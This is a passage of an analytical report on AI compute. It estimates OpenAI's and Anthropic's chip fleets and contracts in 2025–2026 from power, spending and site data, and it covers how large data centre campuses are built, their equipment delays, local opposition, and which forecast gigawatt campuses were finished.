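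To convert the power into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after allowing for the deployment lag. For example, if H100s accounted for 60% of the power needed by the chips Nvidia sold in a year, and older A100s for the other 40%, 100 MW of new capacity would count as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s. This method gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

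OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the estimate from power. Epoch AI uses the two totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divides by rental prices at the time. This gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the estimate from power, but with a wider interval (1.14 to 2.41 million). The spending estimate also supports the IT power reading, because the alternative, just over 1 million H100e, would be around the bottom of that interval. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

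### Anthropic's 1.4 GW

OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in a memo to its own investors, and it had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* wrongly presents the figure as Anthropic's own. Epoch AI uses the estimate for lack of a better one, but allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. With about half of the fleet in Amazon's Trainium2 chips, the estimate comes to 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

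Amazon's campus at New Carlisle offers some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were running there at the end of 2025, which would need about 0.6 GW, and Anthropic was probably the only large user. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, and probably most of a second Amazon site in Mississippi. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates from Anthropic's announced deals that the total was about 2 GW at the start of 2026. Part of the gap may be the difference between IT power and facility power.

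Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with 1.4 GW of capacity. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but 1.4 GW is 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests several explanations: Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper or less efficient, or the two figures may be based on different accounting.

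Lower efficiency explains almost nothing, since Epoch AI's own estimates give Anthropic only about 3% less computing per watt than OpenAI. Timing and price could explain most of the gap. If both fleets grew at steady percentage rates during 2025, Anthropic's average fleet over the year was about 63% of OpenAI's. Anthropic would then have had to pay about a third less for each unit of computing. This is plausible for a company that rents so many Amazon and Google chips, and the discount could be smaller if much of its capacity arrived in the last few months. (The calculation is rough, because Epoch AI derived Anthropic's starting fleet of 209,000 H100e from the same spending reports.)

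The Form S-1 prospectus that Anthropic made public in October 2026 for its planned share sale makes the late arrival more likely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that from the $8.9 billion for the half-year leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, nearly double the quarterly average for 2025. For a fleet of 1.19 million H100e, that is $1.27 per H100e per hour, within the range of $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumes Meta was paying on long contracts at the end of 2025. So 1.4 GW fits Anthropic's bill at the start of 2026 much better than its bill for the whole of 2025.

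### How much they had in 2026

Neither company appears to have published a newer figure for its whole fleet, so estimates for 2026 depend on spending and on individual sites.

Anthropic probably had around 2 GW of IT power by the middle of the year. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half, which would use about 0.27 GW at Trainium2's efficiency. In May Anthropic also rented SpaceX's Colossus 1, whose chips need about 0.35 GW. Adding both to 1.4 GW gives 2.0 GW, before counting part of Colossus 2 and any new capacity from Google, Microsoft or CoreWeave. Anthropic's compute bill rose by 70% between the first and second quarters, which would mean about 2.4 GW if prices had stayed the same. But Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic may have paid SpaceX a large premium.

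By November New Carlisle had 1,037 MW, about 0.4 GW more than at the end of 2025. That raises the total for Anthropic's known sites to about 2.2 GW, which still excludes the capacity that is harder to trace.

Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. OpenAI would end the year with nearly 6 GW if the price per gigawatt stayed the same, or about 4.5 GW if it rose 30%. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), spending accelerated sharply in the second half, so the year's total may have exceeded Brockman's figure.

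In the spring, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. That fits OpenAI's spending but looks high for Anthropic. OpenAI's memo reportedly projected that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. Growing at a steady rate from 1.4 GW to that level would give Anthropic only about 3.2 GW at the end of 2026.

### What Anthropic has signed for

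Anthropic's agreements cover several times the capacity it has running. The table lists those with a known or calculable size.

| Supplier | Date | Capacity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW of TPUs | From 2027 |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| SpaceX | May 2026 | Colossus 1 (about 0.35 GW) and part of Colossus 2 | From May 2026 |
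| AMD | 2026 | Up to 2 GW | — |

Only Colossus 1 was already built when Anthropic signed for it. Anthropic said in April that the Amazon deal would bring "nearly 1GW" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 online by the end of the year. It also said it was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which need about 0.87 GW. The promised gigawatt must therefore be almost entirely new capacity, because otherwise the deal would add very little in 2026. Growth at New Carlisle since the end of 2025 accounts for less than half of that gigawatt, and some of that growth came before the deal. The remaining 4 GW or so of the deal has no public schedule, though Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

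The Google and Broadcom capacity did not exist in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts" from 2027 onwards. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* reported the 3.5 GW figure from a Broadcom filing. By September, Broadcom was telling investors to expect 5 GW of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes the AMD agreement, which lets Anthropic buy up to 2 GW of chips but doesn't by itself supply buildings or electricity for them.

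Other agreements are known only in dollars. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and it added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026. Around the end of September it began signing five-year leases for Anthropic Direct, worth $125.2 billion in rent. Anthropic also leases equipment from Broadcom on five-year terms, so these leases may overlap with the TPU agreement, and adding up the announcements could count the same chips twice.

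According to its prospectus, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun by 30 June 2026, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. These leases were due to start between 2026 and 2028. An amended prospectus, filed on 10 November, raised the company's total purchase and lease obligations to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about three times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute in the second quarter, so the company has contracted for very fast growth. But a payment due in 2027 may be for capacity that starts late, and some of the money may be for equipment Anthropic has yet to install.

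OpenAI's announcements need the same careful reading. In April 2026 it said that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029 (OpenAI, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). By "secured" it meant that it had signed contracts (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*, 2026). In August it leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the campus at 10 GW, while *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Bloomberg, 2026) gives roughly 8 GW of computing capacity for what appears to be the same campus. The larger figure may be power for the whole facility and the smaller one power for IT equipment alone, since a ratio of 1.25 between the two is typical. Only the first 800 MW is due by 2028. In November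 OpenAI agreed to rent a further 457 MW of AMD chips over six years from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026).

### Who has Colossus 1?

SpaceX owns Colossus 1, and Anthropic has rented all of it since May 2026. The site has about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell chips, which together equal 276,000 H100e. As at New Carlisle, the chips count toward the owner's fleet or the user's, depending on the definition. Adding SpaceX's total to Anthropic's would count the site's 0.35 GW twice.

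Before the deal, SpaceX's lab used nearly all of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used 635,000 H100e at the end of 2025, of which 554,000 were at the two Colossus sites and most of the rest came from outside cloud companies. The interval, 587,000 to 787,000, is much narrower than those for the other labs because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it installed at each stage. The main doubt is whether part of the second group of chips at Colossus 2 was running before the end of the year.

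SpaceX has since begun renting out much of its computing as well. At the end of November 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 H100e, so the company owned about 1.75 million across the two sites. Without Colossus 1 and the 110,000 chips that Google began renting in October, which are probably equal to about 280,000 H100e, SpaceXAI has at most 1.2 million. Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and a smaller rental to the start-up Reflection AI reduce that further. SpaceX has not said how large Anthropic's part is, but it can be roughly estimated from the price. Google pays $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, and at that rate Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion would rent about 380,000 H100e. Colossus 1 would account for most of those, leaving about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

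SpaceX was also planning to expand quickly. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company would have nearly 1.44 million chips by the end of the year. Subtracting the planned 660,000 implies that it had about 780,000 at the time. If 230,000 of those were at Colossus 1 and the rest were Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, the second site already had about 1.39 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for late November is only 6% higher, so little of the expansion was running by then.

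Renting Colossus 1 was far quicker for Anthropic than building. Its capacity grew by roughly a quarter within about two months, because the chips were already installed. But the deal only moved computing capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and did not add to the world's supply. A company can therefore expand faster than anyone can build only while another owner has running chips to give up.

The contract guarantees Anthropic only about three months of capacity at any time, worth $3.75 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay until May 2029, which would come to about $45 billion, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic says it usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it could not replace Colossus 1 within the notice period unless another supplier had spare chips. PitchBook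 (2026), a financial data company, estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

By October 2026, Anthropic had signed further agreements with SpaceX that could bring the total to $120.5 billion through 2029. If they have the same notice clause, the larger sum buys more capacity but doesn't guarantee it for any longer. A count of what Anthropic can use today should include Colossus 1. A forecast for the end of 2027 should treat that capacity as likely but not assured, and PitchBook's estimate suggests that Anthropic, at least, has a strong reason to stay.

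### Models that run on a cloud partner's machines

Businesses can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud company. A customer of Microsoft's Azure can send requests to an OpenAI model that runs on Microsoft's chips, and Amazon sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock. It is debatable whether the chips that handle these requests count as part of the developer's computing capacity, because they run its model and may earn it money, but the developer often cannot switch them to research.

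Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models. Those chips could add as much as about 25%, or nearly 0.5 GW. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from the models Microsoft hosted, and Microsoft paid for the computing. OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. This weakens the case for counting the chips as OpenAI's, although they still run its models.

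Anthropic pays for the computing that its cloud partners use to serve Claude, so its reported cloud bill probably includes that computing. It books the customers' full payments as revenue and the partners' share as an expense. That share was $360 million in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers roughly $1 billion of sales through cloud companies. Serving those customers took about 10% of Anthropic's computing, since research and training used most of the fleet. The Amazon agreement likewise includes some new capacity for Claude on Bedrock.

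Accounting rules also make a large difference to reported revenue. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $30 billion would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's rules.

The ratio between the two companies' capacities depends on how they count these chips. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which was 74% of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. If the estimate included the chips that serve Claude through cloud companies, removing them would lower the ratio to about 66%. Keeping them and adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total could lower it to 59%. But OpenAI may have left those chips out of its estimate for Anthropic, as it does in its own count, in which case 74% is already a fair comparison.

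## How a large AI campus is built, and how long each stage takes

A large data centre typically takes one to three years to build, from the first earthworks to the first running chips. The energy data firm Currence gives 12 to 18 months for sites above 50 MW (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Some electrical equipment takes longer than that to arrive, so a developer in a hurry has to order it before breaking ground, and sometimes before the local council has approved the project.

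### From bare land to running chips

The developer first secures land and permits, which in the United States typically cover building, water and air quality. A site normally needs the air permit because its backup generators burn diesel. Epoch AI often estimates a campus's planned size from the generators listed in the air permit application.

Crews then clear and level the ground, put in drainage and pour foundations. The Abilene site covers 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometres. Even so, this stage can go quickly. At one Meta site in 2025, eight weeks passed between land clearing and the first structures, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite review by a company that sells construction forecasts.

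Builders then put up the shell, which is the frame, walls and roof. They often use concrete panels that are cast in a factory, or they cast the panels flat on the ground and tilt them upright. OpenSpace, a firm that serves the construction industry, points out that the speed of this stage sets the pace for all the trades that follow.

Meanwhile, other crews build the substation. Its transformers lower the incoming voltage, for example from 345,000 volts to 13,200, and its circuit breakers cut the current if a fault occurs. Switchgear, a set of breakers and switches, then divides the power among the buildings. Backup generators stand in rows beside each building. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, absorbs the chips' heat and passes it to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside.

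Inside the finished shell, electricians and pipe fitters install the power and cooling lines, and technicians bring in the racks and connect the network. Engineers test each system separately and then all of them together, usually with a simulated power cut to check that the backup supply takes over. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence about a site, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. It postpones the estimated date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

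The building shell is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction, including land. Giga Energy, which makes electrical equipment, attributes 40 to 45% of construction costs to electrical systems, 15 to 20% to cooling and 13 to 14% to the shell in its *Data center construction guide*. Applied to the $12 billion, those shares come to about $5 billion for electrical systems and $1.6 billion for the shell.

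About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, about two months before the first building was fully running. A company with five such campuses at the same stage would need about 15,000 workers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists a shortage of skilled labour among the threats to even high-profile projects.

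### Equipment that takes longer than the building

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives approximate delivery times for equipment, measured from the date of order.

| Equipment | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| Medium-voltage breakers | 4–6 |
| Large batteries | 9–15 |
| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 |
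| Main substation transformers | 36–52 |

Other estimates for transformers are lower. A survey of orders by the research firm Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, for large power transformers. The average was 144 weeks for the largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). OpenSpace cites industry trackers that report waits of more than 160 weeks for substation transformers. The survey is probably the best guide to a typical order, but even its average is longer than the roughly two years needed to put up a building.

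Waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Song and colleagues. Demand is still rising. The equipment supplier Hubbell reported in October 2026 that data centres' purchases of electrical equipment were up 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026).

Developers can avoid some of these waits by changing the design. Ghosh and colleagues prefer open-air breakers to switchgear in metal cabinets, because the cabinets take longer to arrive. They also propose opening a campus without its main transformers. In the first phase, which takes about 24 months, gas turbines and batteries supply the buildings directly at medium voltage. Crews install the main transformers by about month 36, and grid power follows after 48 to 60 months.

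### Which delays move the opening date

The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible opening date. A delay to any of these tasks delays the opening, while other tasks can slip somewhat without affecting it. The table shows a simplified schedule for the first building on a campus, in months from the start of clearing. It uses a 30-month wait for the transformer, close to the Wood Mackenzie average, and allows five months from roof to operation, as Epoch AI does. The other durations, including the 12-month wait for chillers, are assumptions.

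| Task | Start or order | Ready | Needed by | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and grading | 0 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Foundations, shell and roof | 3 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Fit-out, racks and network | 10 | 13 | 13 | None |
| Testing and power-up | 13 | 15 | 15 | None |
| Main transformer (30 months' wait, 2 to install) | −20 | 12 | 13 | 1 month |
| Chillers (12 months' wait, 2 to install) | −4 | 10 | 13 | 3 months |
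| Medium-voltage breakers (6 months' wait, 2 to install) | 2 | 10 | 13 | 3 months |

This building opens in month 15. If rain stops the grading for two months, every later task on the path slips and the opening moves to month 17. If the chillers arrive two months late, the opening date stays the same, because nobody needs them before month 13. A transformer that arrives three months late uses up its month of slack and delays the opening by two months. If both the rain and the transformer cause delays, the opening still moves by two months, because the rain alone would have delayed testing by that long.

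The date of the transformer order matters much more. A developer that orders the transformer on the day clearing starts will receive it in month 30, begin testing in month 32 and open in month 34. The fitted-out building will have stood idle for 19 months. Ordering 20 months earlier avoids this, but the developer must commit money before it knows whether the project will go ahead. According to Global Data Center Hub, developers now buy power equipment years before they have found a customer or approved the project. The risk is smaller for a company with many sites, which can often use a cancelled project's transformer at another site. Waiting for a grid connection can delay the opening by years more.

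### Why the first gigawatt comes after the first opening

Companies open large campuses building by building. Epoch AI estimates that each of Abilene's eight buildings has about 147 MW of facility power. The first was fully running in September 2025, and the campus passed 1 GW with the seventh, about a year later. Epoch AI therefore records when construction starts on each campus, when the campus first operates, and when its facility power reaches 1 GW.

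Opening a campus in stages lets crews move from one building to the next while finished buildings earn money, and it allows equipment and electricity to arrive in batches. If a developer using the schedule above started a building of Abilene's size every two months, the first would open in month 15 and the seventh in month 27. A delay to the third building's roof would not change either date unless it held up crews needed on later buildings.

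In Epoch AI's data, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from just over one year to about 3.6 years, GlobeSt reported when the database launched in late 2025. The range depended on forecasts, because no AI campus had reached 1 GW by then. The range also leaves out projects that failed early, because Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has begun and they have a significant chance of completion. The dates are approximate because permits and satellite images appear at intervals, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time Epoch AI sees that it has passed 1 GW.

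The largest campuses can take several years to finish. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to open its first phase in March 2026 and its last by September 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, listed the campus at 369 MW in November 2026 and 2,715 MW by May 2028. The first number seems to be IT power and the second facility power, as they are for Abilene in the same list. Measured on the same basis, Fairwater had reached about a sixth of its planned size by November 2026.

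### Ways to build faster

Starting with an existing building saves the most time. xAI says it turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months, according to a presentation by the investment firm BOND. Much of the saving came from the factory, since Epoch AI allows 150 days, not much longer, to fit out a building that already has a roof. But few existing buildings suit a very large campus. The Stargate site at Lordstown, Ohio, uses a Foxconn plant that already has a substation, and Epoch AI expects it to reach at most 0.3 GW.

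Prefabrication lets a factory assemble power and cooling modules while crews are still preparing the ground. Eusterman (2026) claims in *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months* that building this way takes less than half as long as an average traditional build, but he is describing his own company's product. The developer has to settle the design earlier, because a finished module is harder to change than a drawing. The modules contain transformers and breakers, so a shortage of those parts can delay the factory as well.

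In 2025 Meta put chips in large, climate-controlled tents with prefabricated power and cooling while the concrete of the permanent buildings was still curing. One of these projects came online faster than any other in SynMax's data. SynMax warns that the tents carry a higher operational risk and leaves them out of its median. Meta's 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average, so a company's record time for one site is weak evidence of how fast it builds the rest.

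Repeating a standard design saves engineering work at each site. SynMax studied 138 American projects due to open in 2025, totaling 9 GW, and found that the median build time was about five months shorter than before. Large campuses were often built as fast as small ones, or faster. SynMax credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures such as Meta's. But a standard design can become outdated at many sites at once. Amazon's usual building holds tens of thousands of Trainium chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks use more power.

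### Local consent

Faster construction helps only the projects that start. Developers had at some point claimed that nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax considered about 200 of them, totaling roughly 10 GW, likely to do so. In July, Currence counted 16 GW scheduled for the year, of which only 5 GW was under construction, and predicted that 30 to 50% of the capacity would be late. But its figures suggest that about 69% would be late if construction takes at least a year, because the 11 GW with no visible progress in July could not open by December. According to Martucci, Goldman Sachs has predicted that only 50 to 60% of capacity will come online as planned.

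Shortages of power, equipment and labour explain many of these delays, but local opposition stops some projects. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Residents worry about electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Opposition can also begin after a project has its site. Song and colleagues describe a utility authority near Detroit that suspended one data centre's water supply for 12 months.

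Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks this opposition. The projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of opposition groups had more than doubled, to 833 in 49 states, as Stan (2026) reported in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*. The count of projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment, which may not be comparable with the earlier totals because they include delays.

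On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centres. Four others banned those using more than 25 MW, about a quarter of the IT power of one Abilene building. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

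*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot and that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data centre development. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory, and a Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for developments costing more than $450 million, so Mahoney overstates the result in writing that every measure except Harwood's banned construction or halted planned facilities.

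A state government can block far more capacity than a town can. Early in 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria, or temporary bans, and Maine's proposal failed by one vote in its House of Representatives. New York has since introduced a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and Cleveland has paused new standalone data centres (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Some governments now adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project.

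### What developers offer in return

Developers promise jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Construction brings thousands of jobs, as at Abilene, but most end when the work is finished. The tax argument is stronger for towns than for states because towns can collect property tax, although some give part of it away to attract a project. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which will cost the state a projected $3.3 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First, cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

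Many developers also offer to pay for their own power, which addresses the complaint about bills more directly. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres raised American wholesale electricity prices by an average of 2 to 6% between 2021 and 2025, with larger effects near big clusters. In Currence's data, projects that generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced sites but nearly half of the capacity. However, on-site generation often means gas turbines, and their air pollution may give neighbours another reason to oppose the project. Mahoney traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site.

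Some developers have begun to contest refusals, with some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

### Does opposition stop capacity or move it?

The figures for blocked and delayed projects are hard to convert into lost gigawatts. The $198 billion for the first half of 2026 represents about 5 GW if it includes chips, at $38 billion per gigawatt, or about 16 GW if it covers only construction, at $12 billion. Either amount is small compared with the 190 GW that Currence says developers have announced since 2024, but large compared with the roughly 10 GW that SynMax expected to open in 2026. Some projects may be counted in both quarters, and a delay is much less serious than a refusal. For example, planners in Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on an Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", but the project could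 still go ahead.

Most local bans don't apply to existing projects. Lordstown banned future data centres, but work on its Stargate site continued. Since construction takes at least a year and often two, most of the capacity due by the end of 2027 should already be under construction. The November votes will therefore mainly affect capacity due in 2028 or later, though they could also affect earlier expansions that need new approvals.

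A developer that loses a site can usually look for another, because AI data centres do not need to be near their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel between Texas and New York, while a chatbot takes around 10 seconds to write a typical long answer. But the developer has to start again with land, permits and a grid connection, so moving is likely to delay the project by a year or more unless it has another site ready. The largest companies are the most likely to have one.

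Projects that move can sometimes connect to the grid sooner. In figures Song and colleagues compiled, the time from planning to grid connection is about seven years in Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas. That speed makes Texas especially important to the industry. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Bans in scattered Ohio towns mostly push projects elsewhere, but a Texas moratorium would close one of the fastest places for them to move.

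## The gigawatt campuses forecast for 2026, and what was built

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five American campuses would each pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. By the end of November 2026 three of them had probably done so, two to four months later than forecast. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio is unlikely to reach 1 GW before 2027. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta is complete but would need more buildings to reach 1 GW. Only two of the five, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, had 1 GW of IT power.

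### Measuring a campus from outside

Companies rarely publish how much of a campus is running, so the score depends on what outsiders can see. From above, an AI data centre is distinguishable from a warehouse by its large cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating power, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it.

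Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is a number between 1 and the peak PUE. It accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove.

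If the number of chips is known, a more reliable formula is available:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 allows for switches and other shared equipment. For the 50,000 Blackwell chips in each Abilene building, at about 1,830 watts each, the formula gives 104 MW, close to Crusoe's figure of 103 MW.

Epoch AI checked the cooling model against a permit for one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit lists a total water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the towers. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW, less than 1% from the model's figure.

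Power is harder to estimate at other sites. Epoch AI's six estimates of one Abilene building's facility power, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, its cooling-tower model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

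Based on specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the model's figure, depending on how fast the fans run. Errors in practice have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimate had been almost exactly right. Where it had another estimate for comparison, such as one based on chip numbers, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI more cautiously states that the model is accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 710 to 1,400 MW for an estimate of 1,000 MW.

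Permits are mainly useful for estimating future capacity, because the backup generators they list often match the finished site's peak power. But owners of the largest AI campuses increasingly install much less backup than the site's peak power.

Opening dates are estimates too. Epoch AI usually starts by assuming that a building opens five months after its roof is finished, then adjusts the date if, for example, construction vehicles are still parked outside. Thermal imaging is better evidence than these signs or the record of a grid connection. SynMax calls it the definitive way to tell whether a building at Abilene is running, because the heat exchangers outside stay cold when the chips are idle. But a warm heat exchanger gives only a rough idea of how many chips are running.

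### Three of five

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five campuses. Facility power is IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene, following Epoch AI's usual assumptions.

| Campus | Forecast to pass 1 GW | Earlier IT power | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power | Passed 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
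| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 398 MW (June 2025), 626 (December), 910 (March 2026) | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 239 MW (October 2025), 490 (April 2026), 946 (June) | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 321 MW (October 2025) | 636 MW | 763 MW | No |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 76 MW (October 2025), 368 (January 2026), 471 (August) | 676 MW | 811 MW | No |
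| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 103 MW (September 2025), 206 (December), 412 (May 2026), 618 (September) | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | November 2026 |

The choice of PUE matters only for Abilene. At a PUE of 1.4, Fairwater Atlanta would have 890 MW and Prometheus 946 MW, both still short of a gigawatt. At 1.2, Abilene would narrowly miss, with 989 MW, but even the lowest of the six estimates for its buildings gives a total of 1,112 MW for all eight.

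Errors in the IT power estimates could change the score more easily. At a PUE of 1.2, a campus needs 833 MW of IT power to reach a gigawatt. Prometheus would reach that level if its true IT power were 23% above the estimate, and New Carlisle would fall short if its true figure were 20% below. Both errors are within the factor of 1.4. The Prometheus estimate is also based partly on a schedule. Drone video from 31 August supports 471 MW, and Epoch AI added the other 205 MW on 30 November because documents gave late 2026 as the completion date for the site's power plants.

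The forecast was more accurate in other respects. The five campuses it named were the five largest that Epoch AI tracked a year later. Epoch AI had also expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and by late November the estimate was 1.475 million.

A sixth American campus is unlikely to have passed 1 GW unnoticed, because reporters and regulators pay attention to sites of that size. Smaller sites are much easier to miss. The 13 campuses that Epoch AI covered in November 2025 held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. (TechSpot mistakenly reported that the sites Epoch AI had missed held 15%.) By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a range of 30 to 79%.

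### What set the pace at each campus

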